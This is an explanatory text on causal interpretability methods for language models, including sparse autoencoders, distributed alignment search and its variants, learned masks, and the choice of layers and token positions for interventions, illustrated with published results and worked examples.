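Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small language model whose activation vectors contain 512 numbers. Each dictionary had 32,768 features, 64 times the length of the vector. The reconstructions missed between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations, so feeding a reconstruction back into the model might change the model's behaviour even before a researcher replaced any feature.

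The solution is to keep the base input's error. To replace feature i, the researcher takes its value from the source run, leaves all the other features at their base values, reconstructs the vector and adds the base error back. Most of the terms cancel:

new activation = base activation + (fᵢ in source − fᵢ in base) × vᵢ

If the feature has a value of 0.2 in the base run and 3.0 in the source run, the researcher adds 2.8 times its direction. When the two values are equal, the model runs exactly as before. However, anything the SAE failed to capture stays at its base value, so if part of the carry is in the error term, swapping the right feature may still leave the answer at 42. When feature directions overlap, adding a multiple of one can also slightly change the activation's component along the others.

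Crowdworkers in the study by Marks and colleagues rated SAE features significantly more interpretable than neurons. Fewer than 100 SAE units accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance at choosing the right verb form for a subject, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. This comparison overstates the SAEs' advantage, because some of the 100 units were error terms, each of which is a whole vector. Removing the error terms in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

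Training an SAE can take more than a day on one high-end GPU, even for a language model with under a billion parameters, and each layer needs its own SAE. For the Gemma and Llama models, researchers can use public collections of SAEs instead of training their own. If they fine-tune the language model, they may have to retrain the SAEs.

### Features found with and without a hypothesis

PCA and SAEs find features without any labels or high-level causal model. Other methods, such as distributed alignment search (DAS), start from a hypothesis. DAS uses gradient descent to learn a subspace where interchange interventions have the effects the high-level model predicts.

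If the starting hypothesis is wrong, testing only for the hypothesized variable may show a poor fit without showing what would fit better. For example, researchers first assumed that a transformer that had learned to play Othello represented each piece as black or white. Later work found that it represented pieces as "mine" or "the opponent's", so the labels changed with every turn.

Methods that don't need a hypothesis are better suited to finding something unexpected. They may still miss a concept or split it across several features, and people or language models then have to work out what each feature means, usually by looking at the texts that activate it most. The resulting descriptions can cover texts that don't activate the feature and leave out others that do.

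Which approach works better seems to depend on the task. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's professions from data in which gender perfectly matched profession. On balanced data, its output matched gender 87.4% of the time. In one comparison, removing SAE features reduced this to 54.3% and raised accuracy on profession from 61.9% to 88.5%. Removing neurons reduced the match with gender to 73.2% and raised accuracy on profession to 75.5%. For steering a model's output, however, Mueller and colleagues cite work in which directions found with labelled examples did significantly better than SAE features.

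### Selecting features with a learned mask

After expressing a vector as neurons, principal components or SAE features, a researcher still has to decide which of them correspond to the variable. One method is desiderata-based masking, which learns the selection by gradient descent:

1. Give every feature a mask weight m between 0 and 1.
2. Run the network on a base and a source input, and set each feature to (1 − m) × its base value + m × its source value.
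3. Compare the network's output with the answer that the high-level model predicts, and adjust the mask weights to bring them closer. The network's own weights stay fixed.
4. After training on many pairs, round each mask weight to 0 or 1. The features with a 1 form the site.

In the earlier swap between 17 + 25 and 30 + 47, training raises the weights of features that move the output towards the predicted 32 and lowers the weights of those that move it towards 42 or 77. For one layer of GPT-2 small, this means adjusting 768 weights together instead of testing every possible group of neurons, though gradient descent may not find the best group.

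In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (2023), Davies, Nadeau and colleagues looked for the components that retrieve the value of a variable. They listed the effects that intervening on the right components should have, which they called desiderata, and trained a mask to select components that produced those effects. They added a penalty that favoured selecting fewer components, and found that rounding the mask's weights after training usually made little difference.

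*MIB* used no such penalty. It gradually lowered a temperature setting from 1 towards 0.01, which pushes mask weights towards 0 or 1. With a typical formula, a weight of 0.62 at temperature 1 becomes almost exactly 1 at temperature 0.01. Without a penalty, however, training does little to remove features that neither help nor hurt, so the number of features selected is weak evidence of how compactly the network stores the variable.

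Training a mask takes fairly little compute. *MIB* used about 300 pairs for eight epochs on simple multiple-choice questions, and about 30,000 pairs for one epoch on addition. But masking requires a hypothesis, even when the features came from a method that didn't. When selected the same way, SAE features were no better than ordinary neurons at isolating the benchmark's variables. This doesn't contradict the crowdworkers' ratings, since a feature can be easy to describe without matching the variable a researcher proposed.

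### Regions and non-linear features

All the units so far represent a feature as a direction or a set of directions, but a network can also store information in other ways. Researchers have found recurrent networks that distinguish some values by a vector's length rather than its direction. Replacing what lies along a fixed direction would not cleanly swap those values.

*From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides the space of activations into regions using a mixture of factor analysers, a statistical model that describes data as clusters, each with its own centre and main directions of variation. A direction can therefore have a meaning in one region that it lacks in another. The model learns the regions without labels, and a mask then selects the parts that match a variable. On the RAVEL tests of city attributes and similar facts, this approach beat PCA and SAEs by 3 to 16 percentage points.

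Other researchers learn a non-linear featurizer directly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on *MIB*, reports that methods using non-linear functions during training located causal variables substantially better. However, a sufficiently flexible function might create a match that the network's own computation doesn't contain.

Mueller and colleagues also suggest larger units that span several layers. For example, researchers could identify all the components that matter for grammar and disable them while the model answers questions. If its answers barely changed, the model might be relying on surface patterns instead of working out sentence structure.

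### Units in the weights

Researchers can also divide a network into parts of its weights, which stay the same while activations change with every input. Zhang and colleagues describe each neuron in an MLP's wide middle layer as a pair of weight vectors. The "key" vector determines which patterns activate the neuron, and the "value" vector determines what the neuron adds to the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 3,072 of these pairs in each layer, or 36,864 in total.

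An attention head can also be divided in two, since one combination of its weight matrices determines which earlier tokens it attends to and another determines what information it copies from them. A researcher can test the two functions separately by replacing the attention scores while leaving the copied information alone, or the reverse. Replacing the head's whole output would not distinguish them.

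Swapping weights instead of activations in an interchange intervention would have no effect, because the weights are identical in the base and source runs. Researchers can instead remove or change a group of weights, or swap the activations it produces. Changing weights is most useful for editing. ROME and MEMIT, for example, alter MLP weights to change facts that a model recalls. AlphaEdit, from 2025, restricts the changes to directions chosen to leave other stored facts undisturbed, and did better than both on several benchmarks.

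### Matching the unit to the goal

Mueller and colleagues illustrate their recommendations with a model that answers multiple-choice questions. If a company wants to know when the model is likely to fail but has no theory of how it works, they recommend that it start with features found without labels, such as those from an SAE, because these may reveal a mechanism that nobody anticipated.

If the company only wants to correct particular wrong answers, it can test every layer or block, find where a change has the most effect, and edit the weights there, without needing to understand the whole process.

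A researcher might instead want to test whether the model represents truthfulness as a separate concept. If they can build pairs of inputs that differ only in truthfulness, the survey recommends learning a subspace of several dimensions. Without such pairs, they may have to use a probe, which gives weaker evidence.

Despite these cases, the survey does not recommend starting with individual neurons or attention heads when there is enough compute. It recommends them mainly for simple tasks where they are likely to have clear meanings, and for cases where a good SAE is unavailable or would take too much compute to train. The *MIB* result supports using neurons more widely when the researcher already has a hypothesis. A mask over neurons uses the same input pairs as a learned subspace and adds no new coordinates, so it is a sensible baseline for more elaborate units.

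## Learning a subspace by gradient descent

A mask over neurons can find a variable only if some group of neurons carries that variable and little else. Distributed alignment search (DAS) removes this requirement by learning which directions in the activation to replace. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces the method with a two-neuron network small enough to check by hand.

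### A variable spread over two neurons

The network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 1 for true or 0 for false, and decides whether both are true. It computes:

- h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂
- output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

A positive output means "true".

| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | False |
| 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
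| 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | False |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

The network answers correctly every time. A natural hypothesis is that the first neuron stores the first input, the second neuron stores the second, and the last step combines them.

Take 0, 1 as the base and 1, 1 as the source. In the algorithm, replacing the first variable gives "true and true", so the answer should be true. In the network, replacing h₁ with its source value gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means false. The swap fails because the first input also contributes to the second neuron, and that contribution stays at its base value of 0.

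This failure is easy to miss because it occurs in only one of the 16 possible combinations of base and source. The first neuron therefore has an IIA of about 94%, while a site with no influence on the output would score 75%.

Now describe the same activation using axes rotated by 20 degrees:

- y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂
- y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂

Substituting the formulas for h₁ and h₂ shows that y₁ equals x₁ and y₂ equals x₂, apart from rounding. The base is therefore (0, 1) in the new coordinates and the source is (1, 1). Replacing the base's y₁ with the source's gives (1, 1). Rotating back gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28, and the output is 0.08, which means true, as the algorithm predicted. All 16 combinations now pass. The hypothesis about the two variables was right, and the first test failed only because the variables don't each have their own neuron.

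### How DAS finds the rotation

In a real network nobody knows the right angle in advance, and the activation has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. DAS learns the rotation as follows:

1. The researcher chooses a location and the number of directions, *k*, that the variable may occupy. The rotation starts out random.
2. The network processes a base and a source input, and DAS rotates both activations.
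3. DAS replaces the first *k* coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotates the result back, and lets the network finish its computation.
4. It compares the network's output with the answer that the high-level model gives after the same swap. The loss is −log(probability of that answer), so it is small when the network is confident in the predicted answer.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to reduce the loss. The network's own weights stay fixed.
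6. After training on many pairs, the researcher measures IIA, preferably on new ones.

If the columns of a matrix Q are the *k* chosen directions, steps 2 and 3 amount to:

new activation = base activation + QQᵀ(source activation − base activation)

Multiplying by QQᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the chosen directions. In the two-neuron example, Q is the single direction (0.94, 0.34). The source and base activations differ by that vector, so the swap adds all of it.

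The directions must be perpendicular to one another and have length 1, so that a swap doesn't stretch the activation and the replaced part doesn't overlap with the part that stays. Mueller and colleagues save memory in *MIB* by learning only the *k* directions they need. With 16 directions in GPT-2 small, this means training 12,288 numbers instead of the 589,824 in a full rotation.

DAS can also align several variables at once by giving each its own coordinates. Training then uses several source inputs, so one swap can take the first variable from one source and the second from another.

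Geiger and colleagues found that training took 502 seconds for a layer of 32 neurons. Testing 32 groups of neighbouring neurons took 31 seconds, but testing every possible group of 16 would have taken about 19 years.

### Testing the method on equality and entailment

The first experiment used the equality task from the hand-built example, in which the answer is "true" if both pairs of objects match or neither does. The researchers trained a three-layer network on the task, with random vectors as the objects, until it made no mistakes. They compared three high-level models. One records whether each pair matches, another records this only for the first pair, and the third stores the identity of the first object. All three solve the task perfectly, so without intervening on the network, the researchers could not tell from its answers which model, if any, it implemented.

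In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 for the model with both relations when each relation had eight directions. With one direction each, it reached 0.88. The best groups of neighbouring neurons scored 0.60. The researchers also converted the learned rotation into the closest arrangement in which every direction is a single neuron, and this scored 0.73. The hypothesis that the network stores the first object never scored above 0.55, where chance is about 0.50.

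In the third layer, the scores for both relations also fell to about chance, presumably because the network had already combined the relations into an answer.

The second experiment returned to BERT and the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. In the earlier study, swapping whole vectors had matched the proposed algorithm on only small subsets of the data. This time, the researchers applied DAS to the vector at the marker token at the start of the input, which BERT uses for its final classification. At layer 9, they found two subspaces, each with 256 of the 768 directions, that matched the algorithm perfectly. One corresponded to the presence of "not" and the other to the relation between the two nouns. The best-matching arrangement of single neurons scored 0.51. The paper's brute-force scores for this task are identical to those for the equality task, which looks like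 a copying error.

Despite the perfect score, the second subspace might have contained the two nouns rather than their relation, which BERT could work out in a later layer. Swapping both nouns would then also swap their relation, so every prediction about the relation would be correct.

The researchers froze the first rotation and learned a second one inside the subspace to test whether half of the subspace held the identity of just one noun. For example, "dog" entails "animal", but replacing only "animal" with "poodle" should remove the entailment. Such swaps succeeded 97% to 98% of the time. The apparent relation was therefore mostly two word identities stored together.

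The same check on the equality network succeeded only 51% of the time, which is about chance. That network seems to represent whether two objects match without keeping the identity of the first object in the same subspace.

The paper reports each of these scores as the best of three training runs, measured on the training pairs. DAS can also raise IIA in an untrained network with very wide layers, so even a high score should be compared with a baseline.

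### Why the directions stay perpendicular

A rotation is sometimes too restrictive. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained small networks to read between 1 and 20 demonstration tokens and then produce the same number of response tokens. One possible program for this task counts up during the demonstration, counts down during the response, and stops at zero.

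The trained recurrent networks carry a vector forward from one token to the next. In one with 20 neurons, two neurons visibly tracked the count, but swapping both gave an IIA of only 0.399. Swapping a single learned coordinate that combined many neurons gave 0.826 in a network of the same size.

When the demonstration and the response used the same token, no rotation gave a high IIA for the counting program. Grant and colleagues then allowed any invertible linear map, so the directions for two variables no longer had to be perpendicular, and IIA rose above 95%.

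The looser map also scored above 95% on a rival program, which keeps separate counts for the demonstration and the response and stops when they are equal. The first program's count is the difference between these two counts, so a linear map can turn one program's variables into the other's. The looser map did not fit every program tested, and on another alternative it scored 72.2% or 89.4%, depending on the task. But its greater flexibility made the score less useful for deciding which program the network was using.

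Non-linear maps make this worse. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) cites a result that unrestricted maps can align any network with any algorithm, so it uses only a linear subspace.

### Learning the size of the subspace

DAS requires the researcher to choose *k*. For a vector with 1,024 numbers, finding the best value could take 1,024 training runs. In practice researchers try only a few values, and Grant and colleagues usually tried two: 16 directions and half the vector's dimensions.

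Boundless DAS, which Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced, learns the size together with the rotation. Gradient descent cannot adjust a whole number directly, because it works through small, continuous changes. Boundless DAS therefore uses a boundary, *b*, that can fall anywhere along the list of rotated coordinates. For a variable whose coordinates start at the beginning of the list, the weight of coordinate *i* is approximately:

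weight = sigmoid((b − i) / T)

The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 at zero, approaches 1 for large positive numbers and approaches 0 for large negative ones. The temperature T controls how sharply the weights change near the boundary. As with a learned mask, the weight sets how much of each coordinate comes from the source.

Training gradually lowers the temperature from 50 to 0.1, which is called annealing. Suppose the boundary is at 100. At first, coordinate 50 has a weight of 0.73 and coordinate 150 has a weight of 0.27, so coordinates on both sides affect the result and the gradient indicates which way to move the boundary. By the end, coordinate 99 has a weight of almost exactly 1 and coordinate 101 has a weight of almost exactly 0. The researchers then round the weights for testing. When there are several variables, each also has a lower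 boundary.

In a sample of 100 runs on a language model, Wu and colleagues found that successful alignments needed only 5% to 10% of the vector, or about 200 to 400 of its 4,096 dimensions. IIA rose quickly and stayed stable while the subspace shrank. In unsuccessful runs the boundary shrank to zero.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found much smaller subspaces after adding a penalty on their size. It tested several Pythia models for information that distinguishes groups of inputs by frequency, and IIA was 1.0 in every model. The subspace had about 29 of 512 dimensions in the smallest model but only about 12 of 2,048 in a model with 1.4 billion parameters, though this comparison covers only one kind of information.

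Boundless DAS still has to run separately at each layer and token position. A common shortcut is to find influential locations first by swapping whole vectors (whole-state patching), then run DAS there. For example, *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026) used patching to find that the full stop after a sentence was influential, then looked for a subspace there with DAS. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to choose the token positions and the subspace. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) narrows down the candidates before running DAS.

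### How Alpaca decides whether a price is in range

Wu and colleagues used Boundless DAS to study Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model trained to follow instructions. Each prompt gave a price range and an amount, and told the model to answer "yes" only if the amount was within the range. Prices ran from $0.00 to $9.99. The ranges were $2.50 to $7.50 wide, because Alpaca made too many errors outside those limits. Within those limits, it was right 85% of the time.

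The researchers proposed four ways to solve the task:

- **Left boundary:** the model records whether the amount is above the lower limit, and does the rest in a later step.
- **Left and right boundary:** it records separately whether the amount is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one.
- **Mid-point distance:** it finds the middle of the range and checks whether the amount is within half the range's width of it.
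- **Bracket identity:** it stores the two limits together as one variable and compares the amount with them at the end.

All four always give the correct answer, but they predict different results after a swap. Suppose the base has a range of $2.50 to $7.50 and an amount of $1.50, while the source has a range of $3.50 to $8.50 and an amount of $9.50. The correct answer to both is "no", but the source's amount is above its lower limit. Under the left-boundary hypothesis, copying that fact into the base should change the model's answer to "yes", since $1.50 is already below the base's upper limit. Copying the source's mid-point of $6.00 would leave the answer at "no".

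The researchers ran the search at seven of Alpaca's 32 layers, from layer 0 to 30 in steps of five. They covered every token from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt, plus the token before the amount as a control. As a baseline, they replaced the learned rotation with a random one.

| Hypothesis | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 0.90 | About 0.50 |
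| Left and right boundary | 0.86 | About 0.50 |
| Mid-point distance | 0.70 | About 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | 0.72 | About 0.60 |

The first two hypotheses had an IIA equal to or above the model's own accuracy of 0.85. IIA can exceed accuracy because a swap sometimes corrects an error the model would otherwise have made. The first hypothesis is part of the second, so the two results support each other.

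On the other two hypotheses, the learned rotations had respectable scores, but these were only about 0.1 higher than those of random rotations. Random rotations do better on these hypotheses because the answers the hypotheses predict are less evenly balanced.

The scores also varied by location. For the two boundary hypotheses, IIA was high around layer 10 one or two tokens after the amount, dropped at the next few tokens, and was high again in later layers at the final token. Elsewhere it was close to the baseline. Wu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca finishes the comparisons soon after processing the amount and later copies the results to the position where it answers. For the two weaker hypotheses, the scores were above the baseline almost everywhere.

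The researchers then checked whether the alignments still worked when they changed the prompts:

- An alignment trained only on the range from $5.49 to $8.49 reached 0.94. Without further training, it reached 0.95 on the range from $2.51 to $5.51.
- With an irrelevant sentence such as "Pigeons love rooftop cinema nights" at the start of the prompt, the two-boundary alignment reached 0.83.
- It also reached 0.83 when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". The alignment failed mainly in the last layers at the final token, where the model is probably preparing the particular word.
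- On prompts that Alpaca answered wrongly, it reached 0.71, so the model may compare the prices in much the same way even when its answer is wrong.

These checks matter because Boundless DAS could also find subspaces in a randomly initialised model of the same design, where IIA reached 0.69. Always giving the most common answer would score close to that, at 0.66, and the random model's IIA fell to zero in all the checks.

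Researchers still use DAS to compare hypotheses in this way. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) examined how models decide which of two measurements is larger. The models might first compute the overall size of each measurement, or they might compare the numbers and the units separately. Swapping subspaces for the separate comparisons changed the models' decisions more than swapping subspaces for the overall sizes did.

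### When the search finds nothing

A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. Wu and colleagues note that the network may represent the variable in a highly non-linear way that a rotation cannot isolate, or that the researcher may not have thought of the right hypothesis.

Dalton (2026) met this problem in a study of addition, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*. The study looked for the carry in two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, one from early in its training to follow instructions and one from the end. Probes could read the carry from the activations of both versions. Dalton then used Boundless DAS on pairs of sums with opposite carries into a chosen column, designed so that swapping the carry should change only the digit in that column.

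On 64 new pairs, the swap produced the complete predicted answer once in the early version and eight times in the final one. Copying the whole activation vectors of eight tokens at layer 27 never produced the predicted answer in a separate set of 64 pairs.

This was a strict test, because a swap that changed the right digit but disturbed another counted as a failure. Dalton lists several possible explanations. The carry may be spread over many locations or represented non-linearly, the search may have covered the wrong locations or trained poorly, or the model may not use a carry the way the algorithm assumes. The experiment does not distinguish between them.

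### Replacing the algorithm with a list of answers

DAS also requires an algorithm that computes the right answer after every swap, and for many tasks nobody can write one. For example, a researcher may be unable to specify how a model answers general science questions. *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, published in November 2026, avoids this requirement by letting the researcher describe the expected answer directly.

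The description has two parts. An answer library lists one possible answer for each value of the variable, and a transfer rule specifies which of these answers the model should give after a swap.

In the earlier example of multiple-choice questions with four labelled options, the proposed variable is the position of the correct option. The library for each question is its labels in order, such as K, T, R, M for the base and P, W, J, S for the source. The rule is that the base should take on the source's position.

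The method then takes its training target from the model's output on the source question. Suppose the model gives S a probability of 0.70 and each of the other three labels 0.05. The four probabilities sum to 0.85, so the labels' shares are 0.06, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.82. After the swap, the base question's labels should have the same shares by position, with 0.82 on M. Gradient descent searches for a subspace that produces these shares, much as in DAS. The researcher doesn't have to provide the correct answer and can pair questions at random.

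Other variables need a different rule. If the variable is a city's continent and the question is about something else, such as the city's language, the rule keeps the base's answer.

The researchers compared the method with published DAS results for the position of the correct option, the answer's label and the carry in addition. At the best layer, it matched or beat DAS in 10 of 12 comparisons and was about one percentage point behind in the other two. Part of this advantage came from more data and longer training. When the researchers equalised the amount of data and training on one task, DAS scored 91.7%, and three versions of the new method scored between 89.0% and 92.0%.

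It did worse than DAS on the city attributes in all six comparisons. The models often spread their probability over many place names and languages, which makes a poor training target. For continents, the most probable entry in the library was correct for only 43.8% of prompts.

How much effort this saves also depends on the variable. For the carry in 47 + 28, the library contains 75 and 65, the sums with and without the carry, so writing the library requires solving the problem. For an abstract variable such as helpfulness, it may be hard to write a short list that covers most of what the model would say.

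### What the paired data contribute

DAS normally trains on carefully chosen pairs of inputs, each with an answer computed by the algorithm. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* measured how much the pairs and the computed answers matter, using the position of the correct option at layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B.

IIA was 91.4% with the chosen pairs and the computed answers as training targets. Keeping the same inputs but shuffling which source went with which base lowered it to 90.1%. When the training targets came from the model instead, IIA was 89.9% with either chosen or shuffled pairs.

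The variety of sources mattered much more. IIA fell to 84.2% when the sources came from the 108 questions already used as bases instead of the dataset's separate source questions. However, random pairing can use any suitable question, and using all 383 brought IIA back up to 90.8%. On this task, a researcher could replace the chosen pairs with a larger collection of ordinary questions with almost no loss in IIA.

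### Training without correct answers

The researchers next trained a subspace on 2,241 ordinary science questions without giving the method the correct answers. Gemma-2-2B answered 79.7% of these questions correctly. For comparison, they trained another subspace towards the correct answers. They then tested both subspaces on 589 new pairs of questions, checking whether the model's answer to the base question became the answer it had given to the source question, right or wrong.

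| Training target | All pairs | Pairs where the model got the source wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model's probabilities for all four options | 94.8% | 85.9% |
| The model's preferred option only | 92.9% | 79.3% |
| The correct answer | 92.4% | 72.1% |
| No swap | 25.6% | 30.6% |

The difference is largest where the model was wrong. If the model picks the second option when the fourth is correct, the activation presumably represents the second. Training towards the fourth then fits the subspace to the correct answer rather than to what the model represents. Most of the benefit came from preserving the probability that the model gave its top option. A target that kept this probability and spread the rest evenly over the other options scored 84.7% on the sources the model had answered wrongly.

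The subspace trained on the correct answers did score higher on the benchmark's own test, which measures whether a swap produces the correct result. It scored 71.5%, compared with 70.0% for the subspace trained on the model's probabilities.

A further test supports the idea that the subspace in the earlier multiple-choice task holds a position rather than a label. The researchers trained it on questions with capital letters as labels and then changed the labels without retraining. When the base and source questions both had lowercase labels, every swap worked. Swaps from a source with numbered options into a base with capital letters worked in 92% to 96% of cases. In the reverse direction, only 45% to 49% worked, although the model answered 95% of numbered questions correctly, so it must use something besides this subspace to answer them. A subspace trained with DAS showed the same pattern.

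### Asking for an answer without a source

An interchange intervention can only insert a value that occurs in some source run. Because the answer library gives each answer a known place, *Programmable Semantic Interventions* can also request an answer directly. It learns a second matrix that converts the difference between the requested and current probabilities into a change within the subspace, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. It also limits the size of the change to keep it comparable to the differences between real prompts.

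On the multiple-choice questions, the model gave the requested answer 94.8% of the time. The science-question test produced the same figure, but for a different measure. The same procedure gave 81.7% with a DAS subspace, 83.9% with a subspace from principal component analysis and 34.2% with a random subspace.

The comparison favours the new method because it trained its subspace for requests as well as swaps. Training for both lowered IIA by 1.9 percentage points and raised success on requests by 7.9. Training a swap-only subspace for longer made almost no difference.

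The method could also produce mixtures that may not appear for any prompt in the data, such as an even split between two options. The resulting probabilities differed from the requested ones by 0.10 on average, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. Swapping in the closest available source gave a difference of 0.18.

Requests were much less successful for the carry, where the model wrote the requested sum 63.7% of the time. With two possible sums, chance is 50%, and swaps from real prompts reached 50.8%. The model preferred the requested sum to the other listed sum 93.2% of the time, so the change usually moved it towards the right sum, but it often wrote an unlisted number instead. With a version that also rewarded the model for keeping its probability on the listed sums, it wrote the requested sum more often, 75.0% of the time, but preferred it to the other listed sum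 only 77.3% of the time.

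## Choosing the layer and the token position

DAS and learned masks search inside an activation vector, so a researcher must first choose which vector to search. A model with 32 layers that processes a 100-token prompt has 32 × 100 = 3,200 residual-stream vectors. If the variable might be split between two of them, the researcher has 3,200 × 3,199 / 2, or about 5.1 million, pairs to consider. At one minute of training per search, DAS would take a little over two days for the single vectors and almost ten years for the pairs.

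### Sweeping over layers and positions

Researchers often begin with whole-state patching at each layer in turn, for either every token or a few tokens chosen by hand. In *MIB*, Mueller and colleagues tried every layer but only a few tokens, which for addition were the last token of the prompt and the last token of the second number.

The results usually appear as a heatmap, with layers on one axis, tokens on the other, and colour showing the size of the effect. When a model recalls a fact, the strong effects tend to move from the entity's name in earlier layers to the end of the prompt in later ones. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) tested swaps at both positions in 83 cases where the two prompts asked for the same kind of fact about different entities. In early and middle layers, swapping the vector at the entity's token succeeded 90% to 100% of the time, compared with about 2% at the final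 token. In late layers, the success rate was 2% to 4% at the entity's token and 88% to 97% at the final token.

Overwriting the entity's token has less effect in late layers because attention heads have already copied the information to later positions. The information may still be present at the entity's token, since a heatmap shows only where a change can still affect the answer.

A token may also carry information even if patching it has no effect. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) patched every text token at every layer of a model that takes both images and text. A token naming a shape carried the request up to layer 19, and a later colon affected the answer from layer 23 onwards. Patching any single token between them didn't change the answer at any layer, although the information had to get from one to the other. The researchers concluded that several tokens carry it jointly.

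### Complete and partial cuts

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain when a swap necessarily transfers the source's whole effect. They define a cut as a set of activations that determines the output, so the input can affect the output only through that set. The residual stream at all positions of one layer is a complete cut if the prompts have the same length and their positions correspond. The vector at the last position after the last layer is also a complete cut.

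Let T be the change in the logit difference when the source replaces the entire input, and G the change when a swap replaces the activations at a site. At a complete cut, G = T for every pair of prompts. Swapping a whole layer is therefore a good test of the code, because any result other than T means the experiment has an error.

A single position is normally a partial cut, because the output still depends on the other positions, which keep their values from the base run. Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate this with a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, judging whether a review containing the words "sweet" and "cherished" is positive or negative. The source is the same review with both words replaced by negative ones. At layer 2, swapping the vector at either word moves the answer about half as far as swapping the whole layer. By layer 10, swapping the vector at "cherished" gives only 0.09 T.

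Patching a partial cut can also have a larger effect than the source itself. On a similar task in Pythia-410m, swapping the vectors at both words gave about 1.2 T at layers 14 and 15. This can happen because the patched run mixes base and source activations, and the effect of such a mixture isn't limited to T.

Some effects appear only after patching many positions together. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) found no visible effect of layer 18 at any single position, but a prominent one after patching all 34 positions at once. This effect came from the layer's attention block and was not guaranteed, because patching one block's output leaves the rest of the residual stream at its base value.

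This doesn't generally justify searching millions of pairs. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 18,221 locations in six small models, alone and together with another part of the sentence at the same layer. Where the second part increased a location's measured effect, the median gain was only 0.002 T. They didn't test pairs in different layers. When swaps at single positions have no measurable effect, swapping a component at every position is a next step that takes much less compute than testing pairs.

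### Why researchers choose the last token of a name

For a name that spans several tokens, researchers usually patch the last token. In "Eiffel Tower", the activations at "Eiffel" don't depend on "Tower", so "Tower" is the first position where they can depend on the whole name.

Sun and colleagues point out that much work on editing and inspecting models assumes that information about an entity is at the entity's last token, although this is not true of every entity. The late-layer results above show that the last token is also the wrong place to intervene once the model has copied the information elsewhere.

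Other concepts are not tied to a name in the text. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) cites evidence that a model represents the harmfulness of a request at the last token of the instruction, and represents its decision to refuse at the last token of the formatting that follows. Searching only one of these positions could miss the concept represented at the other.

### Matching positions in prompts of different lengths

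Before swapping, the researcher has to decide which token positions in the source and base correspond. For example, "Tower" may be the fifth token of the source, while "um", the last token of "Colosseum", is the seventh token of the base.

The simplest solution is to swap only spans of equal length. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) did this when testing how a model uses the names of the options it chooses between, and could match 86% of the name spans. Another solution is to use only the final token, which every prompt has. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compared prompts with and without cues about the user's identity this way, on the grounds that attention has mixed information from the whole prompt into that position. This may not have happened yet in early layers, so the search can place the information in a later layer than the one where it first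 appears.

Researchers can also match tokens by their role, such as the last token of the subject. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how models count characters, groups positions into those before, at and after the word in question to average results over prompts of different lengths.

Mistakes in matching token positions can change how methods compare. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code of CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark of 29 language tasks, passed the base and source positions in the wrong order. This made no difference on ten tasks, where the positions were the same in both sentences. On the other 19, the code read the wrong token in 12% to 100% of training pairs. One of the benchmark's methods replaces the activation along the direction between the average activations of two classes. Correcting the order raised its median score on those 19 tasks from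 58% to 78% of the score for whole-state patching, depending on model size, to between 96% and 98%.

### Circuits that distinguish positions

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a task. Automatic methods for finding circuits usually give each connection one score for the whole prompt, even if the connection does different things at different tokens. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors this causes.

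Suppose a connection has an effect of +100 at one token and −98 at another. The sum is 2, so the method discards an important connection. A second connection might have an effect of 5 at each of 30 tokens. Its total of 150 ranks it above a connection with an effect of 100 at a single token.

Haklay and colleagues measured both errors in GPT-2 small on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Preventing cancellation changed 17.1% of the connections ranked in the top 1%, compared with 3.9% when they used different samples of the data. For the second error, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* later found that cancellation between positive and negative scores at different positions removed 7% to 13% of the total in five models. That range covers all connections rather than changes among the highest-ranked ones, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result.

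The position-aware method scores each connection separately at each token. It also scores connections between tokens, which run through attention heads. A head at one position uses a query vector from that position, and a key and a value vector from each position it can read. The query and keys determine how much attention each position gets, and the values are what the head copies. For each of these vectors, the method computes how the head's output would change if that vector came from the source run. It then uses gradients to estimate the effect of that change on the model's answer.

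To combine scores from prompts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, using what they call a schema. The subject span is "war" in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", but in another prompt it can be "Black Plague", which has more tokens. The method adds up the scores within each span, then averages these sums over the prompts.

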